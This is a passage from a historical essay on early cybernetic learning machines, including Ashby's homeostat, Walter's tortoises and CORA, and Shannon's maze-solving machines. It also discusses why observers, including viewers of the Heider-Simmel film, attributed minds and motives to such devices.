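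Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving flaps on its wings. If a mechanic connects the flaps the wrong way round, the automatic pilot will make a small roll worse and worse until the plane turns over. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would start the uniselectors, which would step until the plane levelled out, assuming it stayed in the air long enough.

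If we judge goal-directedness by disturbing a system and watching what it does, the homeostat is goal-directed in a stronger sense than a thermostat, because it can recover even after someone reverses the connection that had been returning it to stability.

Animals can recover from comparable changes. More than thirty years earlier, a researcher named Marina had cut two muscles that turn a monkey's eye and reattached each in the other's place. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Ashby suggested that the brain had compensated for the crossed muscles as the homeostat's uniselector compensated for a crossed wire.

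Ashby went further and argued that living things must be ultrastable. If a determinate system behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, something in it must have stayed constant, jumped and stayed constant again. This is a good argument that animals contain step-functions, which are variables that change in this way, but it does not show that the jumps are random or that essential variables set them off. To show that, Ashby also had to assume that animals adapt by trial and error, with no trial better than the one before it. He acknowledged that there was almost no direct evidence of step-functions in living tissue, although he thought nobody had looked for them systematically.

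### Training the homeostat and changing its goal

Ashby next acted as a trainer. He connected three units. In each test he pushed unit 1, and if unit 2 moved in the same direction, he forced unit 3 to an extreme position, which started the uniselectors. He did this in the first two tests. In the third, fourth and fifth, unit 2 moved in the opposite direction to unit 1, as he wanted.

The punishment only removed the setting that had produced the wrong response, without indicating the right one. If half the available settings gave the right response, two failures before a success would not be surprising. The more important result is that the right response lasted, because Ashby stopped interfering once it appeared.

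Ashby pointed out that the trainer was part of the system, since his actions depended on what unit 2 did and in turn affected the units. An apparatus that followed the same rule could have replaced him. The same events can be described as "the trainer punished the machine" or as "the combined system was unstable until unit 2 moved the other way", though only the first description sounds as if it were about a mind.

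Up to this point the goal had always been the centre. Ashby showed on paper how to change it without altering the limits that trigger the uniselectors. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps its own variables between 0 and 10, and a converter feeds it a signal of 5*a* − 20, where *a* is the value of something outside the system. To keep the signal between 0 and 10, the system has to keep *a* between 4 and 6, so to an observer it seems to be seeking 5. With a converter that produces 5*a* + 5 instead, the system will keep *a* between −1 and 1, and will seem to be seeking 0.

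As with Watt's governor, no part of this system stores the target, which results from the limits and the converter together.

Ashby then imagined a mobile version that sought bright places. A red filter over its light sensor would make it seek red places and avoid green ones, and a green filter would do the reverse. A device that turned heat into light would make it seek warmth. He thought sex hormones might work just as simply. A hormone that switches between two levels could change what an animal pursues, while the complexity of the pursuit would come from the animal's nervous system.

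### The cost of blind search

Random stepping works well with four units because many settings are stable. If two units have random weights, with positive and negative values equally likely, one setting in four is stable. If each unit also opposes its own displacement, three in four are stable. Ashby tested larger systems by filling tables with random numbers. He said the results proved little, but they suggested that large systems assembled at random are rarely stable. He put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at ten billion.

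Ashby illustrated the difficulty with an example of 1,000 parts, each with a one-half chance of becoming stable in any second. The time they all take to become stable depends on whether each part can stay stable while the others keep changing.

| Condition | Average time | Result for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| All must succeed in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| They succeed one after another, and each success lasts | 1,000 × 2 seconds | About 33 minutes |
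| They all try at once, and each success lasts | The longest of 1,000 waits | About 11 seconds |

Ashby's own figures for the last two cases were about 8 minutes and half a second. He seems to have multiplied by one half where his formulas required division. For the last case he also used the typical wait for a single part, but the slowest of a thousand takes several times as long. Neither error affects his conclusion, because the first figure is longer than any possible lifetime and the others are short.

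He illustrates the same point with car number plates. Someone who wants to see ten cars in a row whose plates end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 will have to wait for about ten billion cars. If they instead wait for a 0, then a 1, and so on, ignoring the cars in between, they will need only about a hundred.

A system can keep its successes if its parts do not disturb one another. Ashby cited an experiment on a sea anemone, which takes in food with tentacles around its mouth. The experimenter alternately offered meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice to one side of the mouth. After eight or ten trials, that side accepted the meat and rejected the paper. The other side still accepted both and had to learn the difference separately.

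Completely separate parts would not be enough for an animal, however. Ashby imagined a kitten that has learned to go right up to its mother when cold and right up to red meat when hungry. If it is both cold and hungry and sees a fire, the two habits together may send it into the flames. He therefore proposed that the parts of a brain are independent some of the time and interact at other times, and that ultrastability also eliminates harmful interactions.

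The calculation gives times only for complete dependence and for successes that last. A brain lies somewhere between the two, so the calculation does not show that this compromise is fast enough. Ashby conceded that he had no proof and that the mathematics had hardly begun. He relied instead on natural selection, which had coordinated the reflexes of the spinal cord by a similar process of random change and rejection. He added that a person gets a great deal of practice. Someone who can cap a fountain pen without damaging the nib has also threaded needles, put keys into locks and done up buttons countless times.

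### Whether the homeostat learned

Ashby spoke at the ninth Macy conference in March 1952, in a session listed as "Homeostasis" on ashby.info, a website about his life and work. At the conference, Bigelow and Pitts questioned him about the machine's learning. *Design for a Brain*, published the same year, contains much of the argument on both sides.

Ashby observed that learning involves at least a change in behaviour caused by past experience. Because a car also behaves differently after a crash, most psychologists added that the later behaviour must be better adapted. The homeostat met both conditions. After he reversed a connection, its needles responded differently to a push, and the new response kept them in range when the old one no longer would. He claimed only that this was "rudimentary" learning and memory.

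Ashby also listed ways the homeostat fell short. A puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day, but each of the homeostat's settings either worked or failed, and a series of failures brought it no closer to success. It also retained little of what it had learned. A child can learn two times three without forgetting two times two, but when the homeostat adapted to a second environment and then returned to the first, it usually had to start again, and took as long as if it had never been there.

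Ashby found one way round this problem, which was to reverse a connection from time to time while the machine was running. This in effect gave it two alternating environments. The uniselectors stepped until they reached a setting that was stable in both, and after that the reversals no longer set them off. But the method soon becomes impractical as the number of environments grows. If a setting has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any one environment, and finding one takes a second on average, then finding a setting that suits three environments will take about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty will take 3.2 billion centuries.

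If learning means building up knowledge, there is a strong objection to saying that the homeostat learned. It kept only its present setting, with no record of the settings that had failed, and unlike a conditioning circuit, it did not store a link between two signals. The homeostat did learn if learning means only that experience leaves behaviour better adapted, but by that definition so would any device that shuffled its connections until an alarm stopped.

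Ashby counted some of the machine's failures in its favour, because he wanted a copy of the brain and brains fail too. If a spring suddenly dragged the needles out of range whenever they passed a certain point, the homeostat would have no warning and would not avoid that point. He compared this with a pike that could not see a sheet of glass and repeatedly struck it while chasing minnows. This is weak evidence that the homeostat works like a brain, because any device that corrects errors only after they occur will fail in the same situation.

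### Turing's suggestion and Battle's robot

In November 1946, the month of that first notebook entry, Alan Turing wrote to Ashby about the ACE, an early digital computer he was working on at the National Physical Laboratory. In the letter, which ashby.info reproduces, Turing advised Ashby to do his experiments on the ACE "instead of building a special machine". He explained that a computer with suitable instructions could model any other machine, so it could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them as Ashby had described.

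Ashby built the homeostat anyway. According to Archives Hub's summary of a later letter, he told Turing that the machine was finished and that he thought the ACE could imitate it. A program would have been enough to test the logic of ultrastability, but Ashby could expose the physical machine to a complication he had not planned for, as the glass fibre shows. A simulation includes only the influences its programmer has written into it.

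In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, the computer scientist Steve Battle describes a small wheeled robot he built to test the mobile homeostat that Ashby had imagined. A program on the robot simulates two homeostat units, but the motors, light sensors and lamp are real. Each unit drives one motor, at any speed from full reverse to full forward. The units have no direct connection, so one can affect the other only by moving the robot, which changes the light reaching its four photocells.

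The brightness of the light was an essential variable. If it fell below a minimum, or if a motor's output stayed at its limit, the program gave the connections between the sensors and the motors new random weights. The program checked every three seconds, and Battle counted a set of weights as stable if it lasted a minute. If the robot hit the lamp, it backed away for a second and changed its weights. If it strayed too far, a separate routine returned it to a set distance from the lamp and also changed the weights. Battle wrote these two responses himself, so the robot did not have to discover how to return from the dark.

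The robot found many stable sets of weights. In the one that Battle analysed in detail, it circled the lamp in reverse, about once every 6.7 seconds, and the light never fell below the minimum. Nobody had programmed it to circle or drive backwards. This supports Ashby's idea that random changes and a limit are enough to produce organised movement around a light.

In many of the other solutions, the robot just spun on the spot. Battle calls these degenerate because he was looking for goal-seeking behaviour, but they are fully adaptive by Ashby's definition. The limit ruled out only darkness, and a robot that spins in a well-lit place stays within that limit as well as one that circles the lamp.

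## Conditioning and maze learning in machines

Psychologists who studied learning wanted to know whether a machine could learn to treat one signal as a sign of another, as Pavlov's dogs did with a bell, or run a maze correctly after one attempt full of mistakes. Both abilities are more specific than the homeostat's return to stability. Machines with each ability existed by 1935, and Walter and Shannon built the best-known ones around 1950.

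### Hull's circuits and the mechanical rat

William McDougall, a psychologist who opposed mechanistic accounts of life, held that nobody could build a machine that changed its behaviour on the basis of memory. The American psychologist Clark Hull set out to show otherwise. He reasoned that if a device made of lifeless parts could do what a conditioned reflex does, then learning needs no special property of living matter. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) traces the series of machines that followed.

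Hull announced the first of these conditioning machines in 1929 with a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein. A lamp stood for the dog's salivation. The "food" button lit the lamp directly. The "bell" button at first only warmed a U-shaped tube of toluene and mercury, in which the toluene expanded and pushed the mercury up to close a contact. If the experimenter pressed the food button while that contact was closed, current also heated a second tube, whose mercury rose until it connected the bell button to the lamp. The bell button then lit the lamp by itself for as long as the second tube stayed warm. Robert Krueger, an electrical engineer, later replaced the tubes with storage cells. These charged during training, ran down when the bell came without food, and partly recovered after a rest, as conditioned reflexes did in Pavlov's dogs.

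In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson hung an iron pendulum among three electromagnets and chose the weakest as the goal. The device strengthened the goal magnet each time the pendulum reached it, and weakened either of the other magnets when the pendulum swung to that one instead. The pendulum took six trials to reach the goal in the first round, then four, two and one in the next three. Hull had earlier worked out the same sequence for an imaginary animal, and Ellson designed the machine to reproduce it. The match therefore shows that Hull's theory was definite enough to build a machine from, but it is not evidence that animals learn this way.

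Thomas Ross's first machine, pictured in *Maze Learning Machine*, had a feeler that followed the slots of a comb-shaped maze. In 1935 he and Stevenson Smith, a psychology professor at the University of Washington, demonstrated a foot-long, three-wheeled "mechanical rat". The press reports in *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze* describe a track with twelve forks. The rat tried the right-hand branch first at each fork, and if it hit a dead end, it backed up past the fork and went left. Its memory was a disk with twelve tabs, one for each fork. The disk turned once per run, and by the end each tab was up or down, depending on which branch had worked. The rat made no mistakes on the second run.

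Smith told reporters that the machine remembered "far better than any man or animal". *Popular Science* said that he meant it to show how automatic reflexes differ from thinking. Ross used the machine to make nearly the opposite point, against people who said that no machine could ever behave intelligently.

The machines refuted McDougall's claim as he had stated it, since a warm tube or a raised tab is a lasting effect of experience that changes later behaviour. Hull claimed little more for them. According to Cordeschi, Hull thought that an animal learning by simple trial and error might be called purposive, but that this did not give it a purpose "involving a plan". He said a machine that planned would need a radically new kind of automatic mechanism.

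### What CORA stored

Boden writes that Walter, as a young man, studied conditioning with a group of Pavlov's students visiting from St Petersburg, and met Pavlov briefly. CORA, short for "conditioned reflex analogue", grew out of his earlier circuit NERISSA, which imitated the behaviour of nerves.

A circuit that learns from pairings has to distinguish a regular pairing from a coincidence. If a whistle sounds once just before a tortoise bumps into a chair, the tortoise should not avoid whistles from then on. Walter's circuit therefore stretched the whistle signal into a short trace and registered only the onset of the light or touch. Whenever that onset fell within the trace, the circuit added the overlap to a running total. Once the total passed a threshold, it set off an electrical oscillation. While the oscillation lasted, the whistle alone produced the response that had previously needed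 the light or touch.

In a simplified model of the running total, each pairing adds 1, and a tenth of the total leaks away before the next pairing. After *n* pairings,

total = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

With a threshold of 7, the circuit needs twelve pairings, since eleven bring the total to about 6.9 and the twelfth raises it to about 7.2. If the pairings come further apart, so that a fifth of the total leaks away each time, the total can never rise above 5, and the circuit learns nothing however long the training lasts. A few accidental pairings spread over an afternoon would leave no association.

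CORA stored the association as the oscillation, which died away like the sound of a struck bell. Boden says that CORA, like Pavlov's dogs, needed an occasional reminder, in which the light or touch again followed the whistle. CORA retained nothing of its training except the remaining oscillation, and had no record of when the pairings had occurred or how many there had been. It distinguished the whistle from other sounds only because Walter had tuned the input to that pitch.

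After repeated pairing with a light, the whistle alone would make a tortoise move forward, and after pairing with a bump, it would make the tortoise turn away as if it had hit something. Walter noted that the machine was responding to part of a combination as if the whole were present, and called this essentially the same process as recognising a pattern. The comparison is a stretch, because a person who recognises a face from a glimpse can also tell it from faces with the same parts arranged differently, whereas CORA detected only whether a single sound had occurred.

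### Whether CORA ever moved

It is uncertain how much of this learning took place in a moving tortoise. *A Machine that Learns* (Scientific American, August 1951) gave Walter's learning tortoise its own species name, *Machina docilis*. IEEE Spectrum reports that he trained such tortoises to approach a whistle with no light present. Boden says that CORA worked only as a box on a bench and that Walter did not build it into a tortoise, but also that he connected it to the circuitry of a moving one.

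By Walter's account, he taught a tortoise to get around a stool to reach its hutch by blowing a police whistle and kicking it. After about a dozen lessons he took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the tortoise swerved as though the stool were still there. Surviving photographs show a light-streak curving around a stool and a similar streak without the stool, but they cannot show whether he blew the whistle, and the tortoise's path often curved for other reasons. Better evidence comes from a newspaper correspondent who attended a conference in Paris in January 1951. He reported that CORA, then a red-and-black tortoise, at first ignored Walter's whistle but responded to it after a flash of torchlight had followed it about twenty times. In his notes of about 1960, which Holland prints, Walter wrote that the ordinary tortoise could not learn from experience, "though another similar model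 can".

The surviving box is a later one, which the Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953* credits to Bunny Warren and dates to about 1953. Walter most likely fitted a learning circuit to a tortoise for a short time around 1951 and afterwards had the demonstration box made separately. People who have seen only the box have good reason to doubt that a tortoise ever had such a circuit, but the box is not evidence against it.

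Walter also tried to teach the machine two lessons at once. His police whistle had two notes, and he trained the machine to treat one as an obstacle and the other as food. When he blew both, it went off into a dark part of the room and circled there for about five minutes. He called this a neurosis and listed three cures: leaving the machine alone until the associations faded, switching it off and on again, and cutting out the learning circuit. He was deliberately comparing these to the psychiatric treatments of the time, and the third was equivalent to a lobotomy.

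### Shannon's finger

In March 1951 Shannon showed the eighth Macy conference a machine that solved mazes by moving a metal finger. *Maze-Solving Mouse* dates its construction to 1950. *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine* (Sugimoto, 2010) reconstructs the machine from the conference transcript and a typescript Shannon wrote at Bell Laboratories.

The maze was a 5 × 5 grid of squares. Shannon could put wire barriers between any two adjacent squares. A motor moved a carriage east and west, and a long screw across the carriage moved the finger north and south. When the finger touched a barrier, it closed a circuit and went back to the centre of the square. The goal was a metal disk that Shannon could pin into any square. When the finger touched the disk, a lamp lit, a bell rang and the motors stopped.

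About 75 relays controlled all this, and 50 of them were memory, two for each square. Each pair recorded the direction in which the finger had last left its square. A relay is either on or off, so a pair has four possible states, one for each compass direction.

The machine had two rules for using these records. While exploring, it entered a square, turned 90 degrees anticlockwise from the direction recorded for that square, and tried to leave that way. If it met a barrier, it turned another 90 degrees and tried again. The first time through the four directions, it skipped the side it had come from, so it went back only if every other side was blocked. Shannon added the skip during development, and without it the machine took about three times as long. Once the finger had reached the goal, the machine left each square in the recorded direction without turning.

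### A maze worked by hand

A nine-square maze is enough to show what the two rules do. The finger starts in square 2, and the goal is in square 6.

| West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (start) | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 (goal) |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

Barriers separate 2 from 5, 3 from 6, and 4 from 7, and a wall runs around the outside. Every other side is open. If all the memories begin at "south", the finger tries east first in any square it has not visited, because turning anticlockwise from south gives east, then north, then west.

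| Move | In square | What the finger does | Recorded exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | East is open, so it goes to 3 | East |
| 2 | 3 | Every side is blocked except the one it came from, so it returns to 2 | West |
| 3 | 2 | Turns from east to north, which is blocked, then west, and goes to 1 | West |
| 4 | 1 | Skips east, finds north and west blocked, and goes south to 4 | South |
| 5 | 4 | East is open, so it goes to 5 | East |
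| 6 | 5 | East is open, so it reaches the goal in 6 | East |

Square 3 is a blind alley, and the finger wastes two moves on it. When the finger leaves square 2 again on move 3, the machine replaces "east" with "west" in its memory of that square. If Shannon now puts the finger back at square 2, it follows the recorded exits to squares 1, 4, 5 and 6, and reaches the goal in four moves. The new route omits the blind alley because the finger later left square 2 in a better direction, not because the machine identified square 3 as a mistake.

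This works in any maze. If each square the finger has visited is labelled with the number of the move on which the finger last left it, then each recorded exit leads either to the goal or to a square with a higher number, because the finger left that next square on a later move. The numbers keep rising along the route, so the route cannot repeat a square and has to end at the goal. The same argument covers every square visited during the exploration, so the finger can start again from any of them. In this maze, a finger placed in square 3 goes west to 2 and then follows the same route.

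Without the skip, the finger would have gone straight back from square 1 to square 2 on move 4, visited the blind alley again, and reached the goal in ten moves instead of six. Sugimoto reports that a first solution on the full grid usually took between 100 and 200 moves, and that the hardest maze with the least favourable memories took fewer than 1,000.

### The loop called a neurosis

Suppose Shannon moves the barrier between squares 2 and 5 to between 5 and 6. The finger can still reach the goal through squares 8 and 9, but the machine follows its recorded exits from 2 to 1, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 5. At 5 the finger tries east, hits the new barrier, turns north and goes through the new gap into square 2. The recorded exits now form a loop, and the finger could go around it forever, although it passes within three moves of the goal each time.

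At the conference, a listener called this kind of loop a neurosis, and Shannon accepted the word. He had already included a counter to end such loops, which he called a discouragement circuit in his typescript. A route through 25 squares that never repeats a square has at most 24 moves. If the finger has made 24 moves without reaching the goal, the recorded exits cannot be leading it there, and the machine goes back to exploring.

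In the small maze this happens after six trips around the circle, with the finger back in square 2. It tries the blind alley again, returns, and goes on through 1 and 4 to 5. This time it turns past north, skips west because it came from there, and goes south to 8, then to 9 and the goal. The whole trip from square 2 takes eight moves. Only square 5 has lost a direction that used to work, and the records in squares 1, 2 and 4 are unchanged.

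The new route from square 2 takes six moves, though the finger could now do it in four by going directly from 2 to 5. In general, the memories hold only a route without repetitions, although Sugimoto says they held the shortest route to the goal. The machine never compares the lengths of two routes, and once it has one that works, it does not search for another.

"Neurosis" fits the loop in that the machine keeps repeating behaviour that has stopped succeeding, but it fits little else. Walter's tortoise went wrong because he had trained it to make two incompatible responses and then called for both. Shannon's finger has no conflicting responses. It loops because it follows records that were correct until someone moved a barrier.

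### Theseus

Most people remember a later machine, in which a wooden mouse ran through a maze with aluminium walls. *Life* and *Time* both wrote about it in 1952. Its name, Theseus, has caused some confusion because Shannon had already used it as the title of his typescript on the finger machine. In it, he suggested replacing the finger with a magnetic mouse. According to Sugimoto, the new machine probably kept the main circuits of the old one.

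The mouse contained a bar magnet and had three wheels and copper whiskers. A motor-driven electromagnet beneath the metal floor replaced the finger and pulled the mouse along. When the whiskers touched a wall, current flowed through them, and the electromagnet backed the mouse away and turned it. A Bell Laboratories description, reprinted in *“Theseus” Maze-Solving Mouse*, lists 40 relays to control movement and 50 for memory, all of them under the floor. It reports that the first run took a minute or two and the next took 12 to 15 seconds.

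According to the same description, the mouse could solve more than a million million mazes. The maze had 40 wall slots, one between each pair of neighbouring squares. Each slot could be full or empty, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 million million, arrangements. Some of these would have sealed off the goal, so the figure is a little too high.

Time magazine observed that Shannon's mouse Theseus "isn't much of a mouse", since its brains were under the floor. If Shannon had replaced it with another magnetic mouse after the first run, the new mouse would have gone directly to the goal through a maze it had never entered. The whole apparatus learned the maze, not the mouse that spectators were watching.

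Bell Laboratories presented the mouse as research on telephone exchanges, which used the same relays and also had to find a free path to a particular place. It did so partly for policy reasons. The American government had brought an antitrust suit against the laboratory's parent company in 1949, and a settlement in 1956 kept the parent company out of the computer business. Sugimoto finds that it was 1975 before an official history credited the mouse with turning researchers' attention to what computers could do besides arithmetic.

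### Memory, goal and forgetting

"Memory", "goal" and "forgetting" refer to quite different things in these machines.

| Machine | What it retains | What counts as the goal | How it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and Baernstein's circuit | A link from one button to the lamp | None | The tube cools |
| Smith and Ross's rat | Left or right for each of twelve forks | The end of the track | The tabs stay as they are until something moves them |
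| CORA | The strength of one association | None, unless a tortoise supplies one | The oscillation dies away |
| Shannon's two machines | One direction for each of 25 squares | Contact with a terminal | A later exit replaces an earlier one |

The rat's disk stored turns in the order of the forks and advanced one step at a time. If placed at the sixth fork with the disk at the beginning, the rat would have taken the turn stored for the first. Shannon's machines instead stored a direction for each square, so they could start from any square they had visited. If placed in a part of the maze it had not visited, Theseus explored until it reached a square it had, then went straight to the goal.

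The 25 directions stored in Shannon's machine were not a map, because they did not record where the barriers or the goal were. Hull had written in 1930 that an organism that learns comes to carry "a kind of replica" of part of the world, and the stored directions look like one, but they were useful for reaching only one place. If Shannon had moved the terminal to another square and left the barriers alone, the finger would have run to the old position and then left by whatever direction that square held. The machine would have had to explore again, whereas a person with a map could have used it to work out a new route.

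The goal also had no influence on the search until the finger touched it. A tortoise that has found a lamp can correct its course because the light reaches its photocell from a distance. Hitting a barrier gave no information about the terminal's distance or direction, so there was no error for negative feedback to reduce. Shannon's machine still counts as goal-directed in the behavioural sense, since it reached the terminal from different starting points and after changes to the maze. This suggests that a machine can reach a goal reliably through persistence and a rule for stopping, without the feedback from the goal that the 1943 article treated as essential to teleology.

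CORA's associations faded with time, whether or not they were still useful. The directions recorded in Shannon's relays did not fade. Even when the counter ended the goal run, it did not erase them, and they served as the starting points for the next exploration. The Bell Laboratories description says that the mouse could forget one solution and learn another, but this combines two processes, since the machine stopped following its record all at once and replaced it one square at a time.

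### Searching without chance

People who watched Shannon's machine saw it as searching, although, unlike the homeostat, it had no random element. Given the same maze, starting square and relay settings, it would have repeated every wrong turn.

One reason is that they saw the finger but not the relays. The finger could enter the same square from the same side twice and leave in different directions, because the recorded exit had changed in between. To someone who did not know about the record, it looked as if the machine had decided to try something else. Hendrik Bode, who directed mathematical research at Bell Laboratories, used the machine as an example in an internal paper of March 1951. He pointed out that a few rules about how the finger left each square completely determined its behavior, and that this had not been obvious beforehand.

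The rule also ensures that the finger eventually reaches the goal if there is an open path to it, provided that nobody moves the barriers in the meantime. Suppose that the finger explored forever without reaching such a goal. There are only 25 squares, so it would have to enter at least one of them infinitely many times. On each visit it continues turning from the last exit, so every open side of that square comes up again and again. Each time a side comes up, either the finger leaves by it or the machine skips it because the finger has just come in that way. In both cases the finger visits the square beyond. That neighbour must therefore also receive infinitely many visits, and so must each square along the path to the goal, including the goal itself, which contradicts the assumption.

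Random turns would also have reached the goal eventually, but an unlucky run could have taken any length of time. A searcher that has to cover every possibility often does better with a fixed order than with chance, as when someone looks for a lost ring by going through a house room by room.

According to Hull, people took "persistence of effort at solution by means of varied response" as the mark of purpose in animals. The sensing finger of Shannon's maze-solving machine persisted and varied its responses by means of a quarter-turn rule and two relays for each square.

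## Why observers saw minds in the machines

People who watched the sensing finger of Shannon's maze-solving machine said that it was searching. They described Walter's tortoises in much richer terms. Many of those descriptions came from Walter himself, who began writing them before he had built a tortoise.

### A tortoise on the radio

On 25 February 1948 Walter gave a BBC radio talk about a mechanical pet he meant to build. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) quotes the transcript. The pet would moan in cold, damp weather, sit by the fire in the evening and run back under the sofa at a loud sound. It would also prefer women to men and give intruders electric shocks. Walter challenged anyone to tell whether it was alive, "when it is finished", without watching it for a long time.

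Three days later, a New Zealand newspaper reported that Walter had already made the tortoise. The Otago Daily Times' *American Brain Expert’s Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities* (1948) repeated the Daily Express's challenge but left out the words "when it is finished". It reported that the tortoise purred at visitors in silk stockings and sulked if people teased it. An Australian version of the story, *This Toy Tortoise Begs and Sulks*, reported that Walter was perfecting the creature in his Bristol laboratory.

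These reports match the talk so closely that journalists were probably describing a planned machine as if it already existed. If the reports were accurate, the first tortoise would date from February 1948 or earlier, but Jones, following the historian Andrew Pickering, says that Walter started building at Easter, a few weeks after the broadcast.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson mocked the idea on the radio in September 1949, without naming Walter. He agreed that someone could build a tortoise that seemed to dislike cold and damp and to fear loud noises, but he thought a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Nobody ever built the tortoise described in the broadcast, and the ones Walter showed the press that December couldn't detect cold, damp or sound.

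The December newspaper stories varied in accuracy. Holland credits the Daily Express with accurate technical details, but another paper promised toys that could think, climb stairs and recharge themselves from the light in a room. It also said they gave an electric shock if disturbed, a claim that seems to be left over from the 1948 talk. Walter played along, comparing the tortoise's two cells with the brain's ten thousand million and remarking that most people "get along with using as few as possible".

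### Captions and a newsreel

A notice above the tortoises' hutch gave their Latin name, their habitat ("W. England") and a request not to feed the machines. It was plainly a joke about zoos. Scientific American likewise put quotation marks around "free will" when it advertised Walter's 1950 article. Other writers left out such signs that the language wasn't literal. Time's *Paradise Lost* called Elmer and Elsie "happy beasties", and Nautilus has since reported that Walter saw the tortoises as the beginnings of a new species.

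The captions in "Accomplishments of an Artefact" are harder to classify. One photograph illustrates "Discernment", because the tortoise ignores a candle while it moves around an obstacle. Another illustrates "Social Organisation". Two tortoises attract each other with their headlamps and circle in a "co-operative" society, until someone turns on the hutch lamp and they begin a "ruthless competition" to get in.

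Each caption describes something the machines plausibly did, but the wording also suggests why they did it. "Discernment" suggests that the tortoise compared the obstacle with the candle and dealt with the more urgent one, but a tortoise touching an obstacle couldn't respond to light at all. "Competition" suggests rivals, but a tortoise could detect another tortoise only as a light or a bump. Two tortoises heading for the same lamp through a narrow door will jostle, whatever goes on inside them.

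The commentator in the BBC newsreel of about 1950 used this kind of language, saying that Elsie "sees" and that running home to recharge let her "lead a much gayer life". The filming added to the effect. Holland found that part of the film runs at double speed, and someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the closing scene. A tortoise's usual loops and pauses were the best visible clue to how it found a lamp, and without them Elsie looked something like a pet that knew its way home.

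Walter wasn't the only person to talk like this. Boden writes that a robot dog built for the 1939 New York World's Fair had "committed suicide". She retells a report that the dog drove out through an open door toward the lights of a passing car and was run over.

### The pen at the Festival of Britain

In 1951, about 214,000 people paid to see the Festival of Britain's science exhibition at the Science Museum in South Kensington, where two robot tortoises moved around in a pen. A third had a transparent shell that showed its components. Visitors could press buttons to switch on lamps at floor level, and a notice warned them that the tortoises' behaviour was "complicated and sometimes unpredictable".

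The tortoise exhibit was a favourite, according to the Science Museum Group's *Cybernetic tortoise, developed to help with studies on brain function*. Visitors were responding to the way the machines moved more than to their looks. Rettschlag's *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter* describes tin boxes on three wheels that looked only slightly like tortoises, and the magazine Punch compared them to electric kettles.

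Punch also reported that a tortoise would usually creep toward a lamp a visitor had lit, but would sometimes get "temperamental" and crawl off. This description makes the tortoise seem to have a mind whatever it does, because it seems obedient when it comes and moody when it doesn't. Even a breakdown could be described as a mental condition. Nahum says that when the two tortoises barely responded on the day of Turing's visit, Turing's friend Robin Gandy joked that Elmer had general paralysis of the insane, a psychiatric illness caused by syphilis.

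At a scientific meeting a few years later, Elsie amused the audience by seeming fascinated with women's legs. Boden attributes this to light reflecting off their nylon stockings. In 1948, before the tortoise was built, newspapers had already attributed a similar interest to it.

### What colleagues and historians made of it

Walter's colleagues in the Ratio Club had mixed feelings. He brought a tortoise to at least one meeting, where it fascinated the physicist Thomas Gold, who wondered whether the same principle could guide a lawnmower. But Boden says the publicity put off some members, even though they were better placed than anyone to see the point of the machines. Walter was also a radio and television personality with a reputation as a womaniser, which, according to Husbands and Holland, did not help his standing with the scientific establishment.

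For nearly thirty years, most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys. Boden blames both the publicity and Walter's failure to publish an extended account of what the tortoises meant for theory. Scientists who disliked claims that a machine had free will had little else to judge the tortoises by, and could easily overlook the more modest result that two valves can produce several distinct patterns of behaviour.

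Historians have since asked what the tortoises were for. Rhodri Hayward, in *The Tortoise and the Love-Machine* (2002), treats them as "mechanical accomplices" that helped Walter sustain his research and spread his arguments, as did his assistants and brain-wave analysers. Asaro, in *Working Models and the Synthetic Method*, describes the tortoise and the homeostat as working models that connected neurons to behaviour. Boden values the tortoises mainly for anticipating the robotics of the late 1980s. These views are compatible, because a machine can be both a useful model and good advertising, but Hayward's view best explains why the tortoises persuaded people who knew nothing about the circuit.

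Pickering, whom Jones quotes, stresses that the cyberneticians were imitating the brain's ability to act and adapt, not its knowledge or reasoning. He adds that someone who knows every component of a tortoise still has to run it to find out what it will do. This unpredictability helps to explain why even Walter used words such as "free will", since it is natural to talk about a machine that surprises us as if it had a will.

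### Triangles with motives

A few years before the tortoises, the psychologists Heider and Simmel found that people would describe motives even in cardboard shapes moving on film. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), they made a short silent film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a door. They laid the cardboard figures on a glass plate and photographed them, moving them slightly between exposures.

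Heider and Simmel showed the film to 114 women at Smith College in Massachusetts, in three groups. According to Gordon and Hobbs (2017), the first group had only to "write down what happened in the picture". Nearly all of them described living beings with motives, usually people. The experimenters told the second group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons and then asked them ten questions. The third group saw the film backwards.

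UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, made for a class that repeated the exercise in 2025, lists how the 1944 viewers described each figure:

| Figure | Description | Share of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Large triangle | Aggressive, a bully | 97% |
| Small triangle | Brave, defiant | 47% |
| Small triangle | Sly, clever | 36% |
| Disc | Frightened, timid | 75% |

Heider and Simmel's questions encouraged the striking agreement about the large triangle. Questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" and "Why did the two triangles fight?" presuppose that the triangles are people and that they fought. The first group, which was not asked these questions, is better evidence that people see motives without prompting.

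Heider and Simmel had planned every movement in the film, so a viewer who saw a bully chasing a victim may only have recovered the story they put there. The reversed film partly answers this objection, because nobody had written the backward story. Orphan Film Symposium's *National Science Foundation grants* (2008) points out that all but two of its viewers still interpreted the movements as human actions, contrary to a later writer's claim that the illusion disappears when the film runs backwards. More films would help, since many researchers still use the original, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes.

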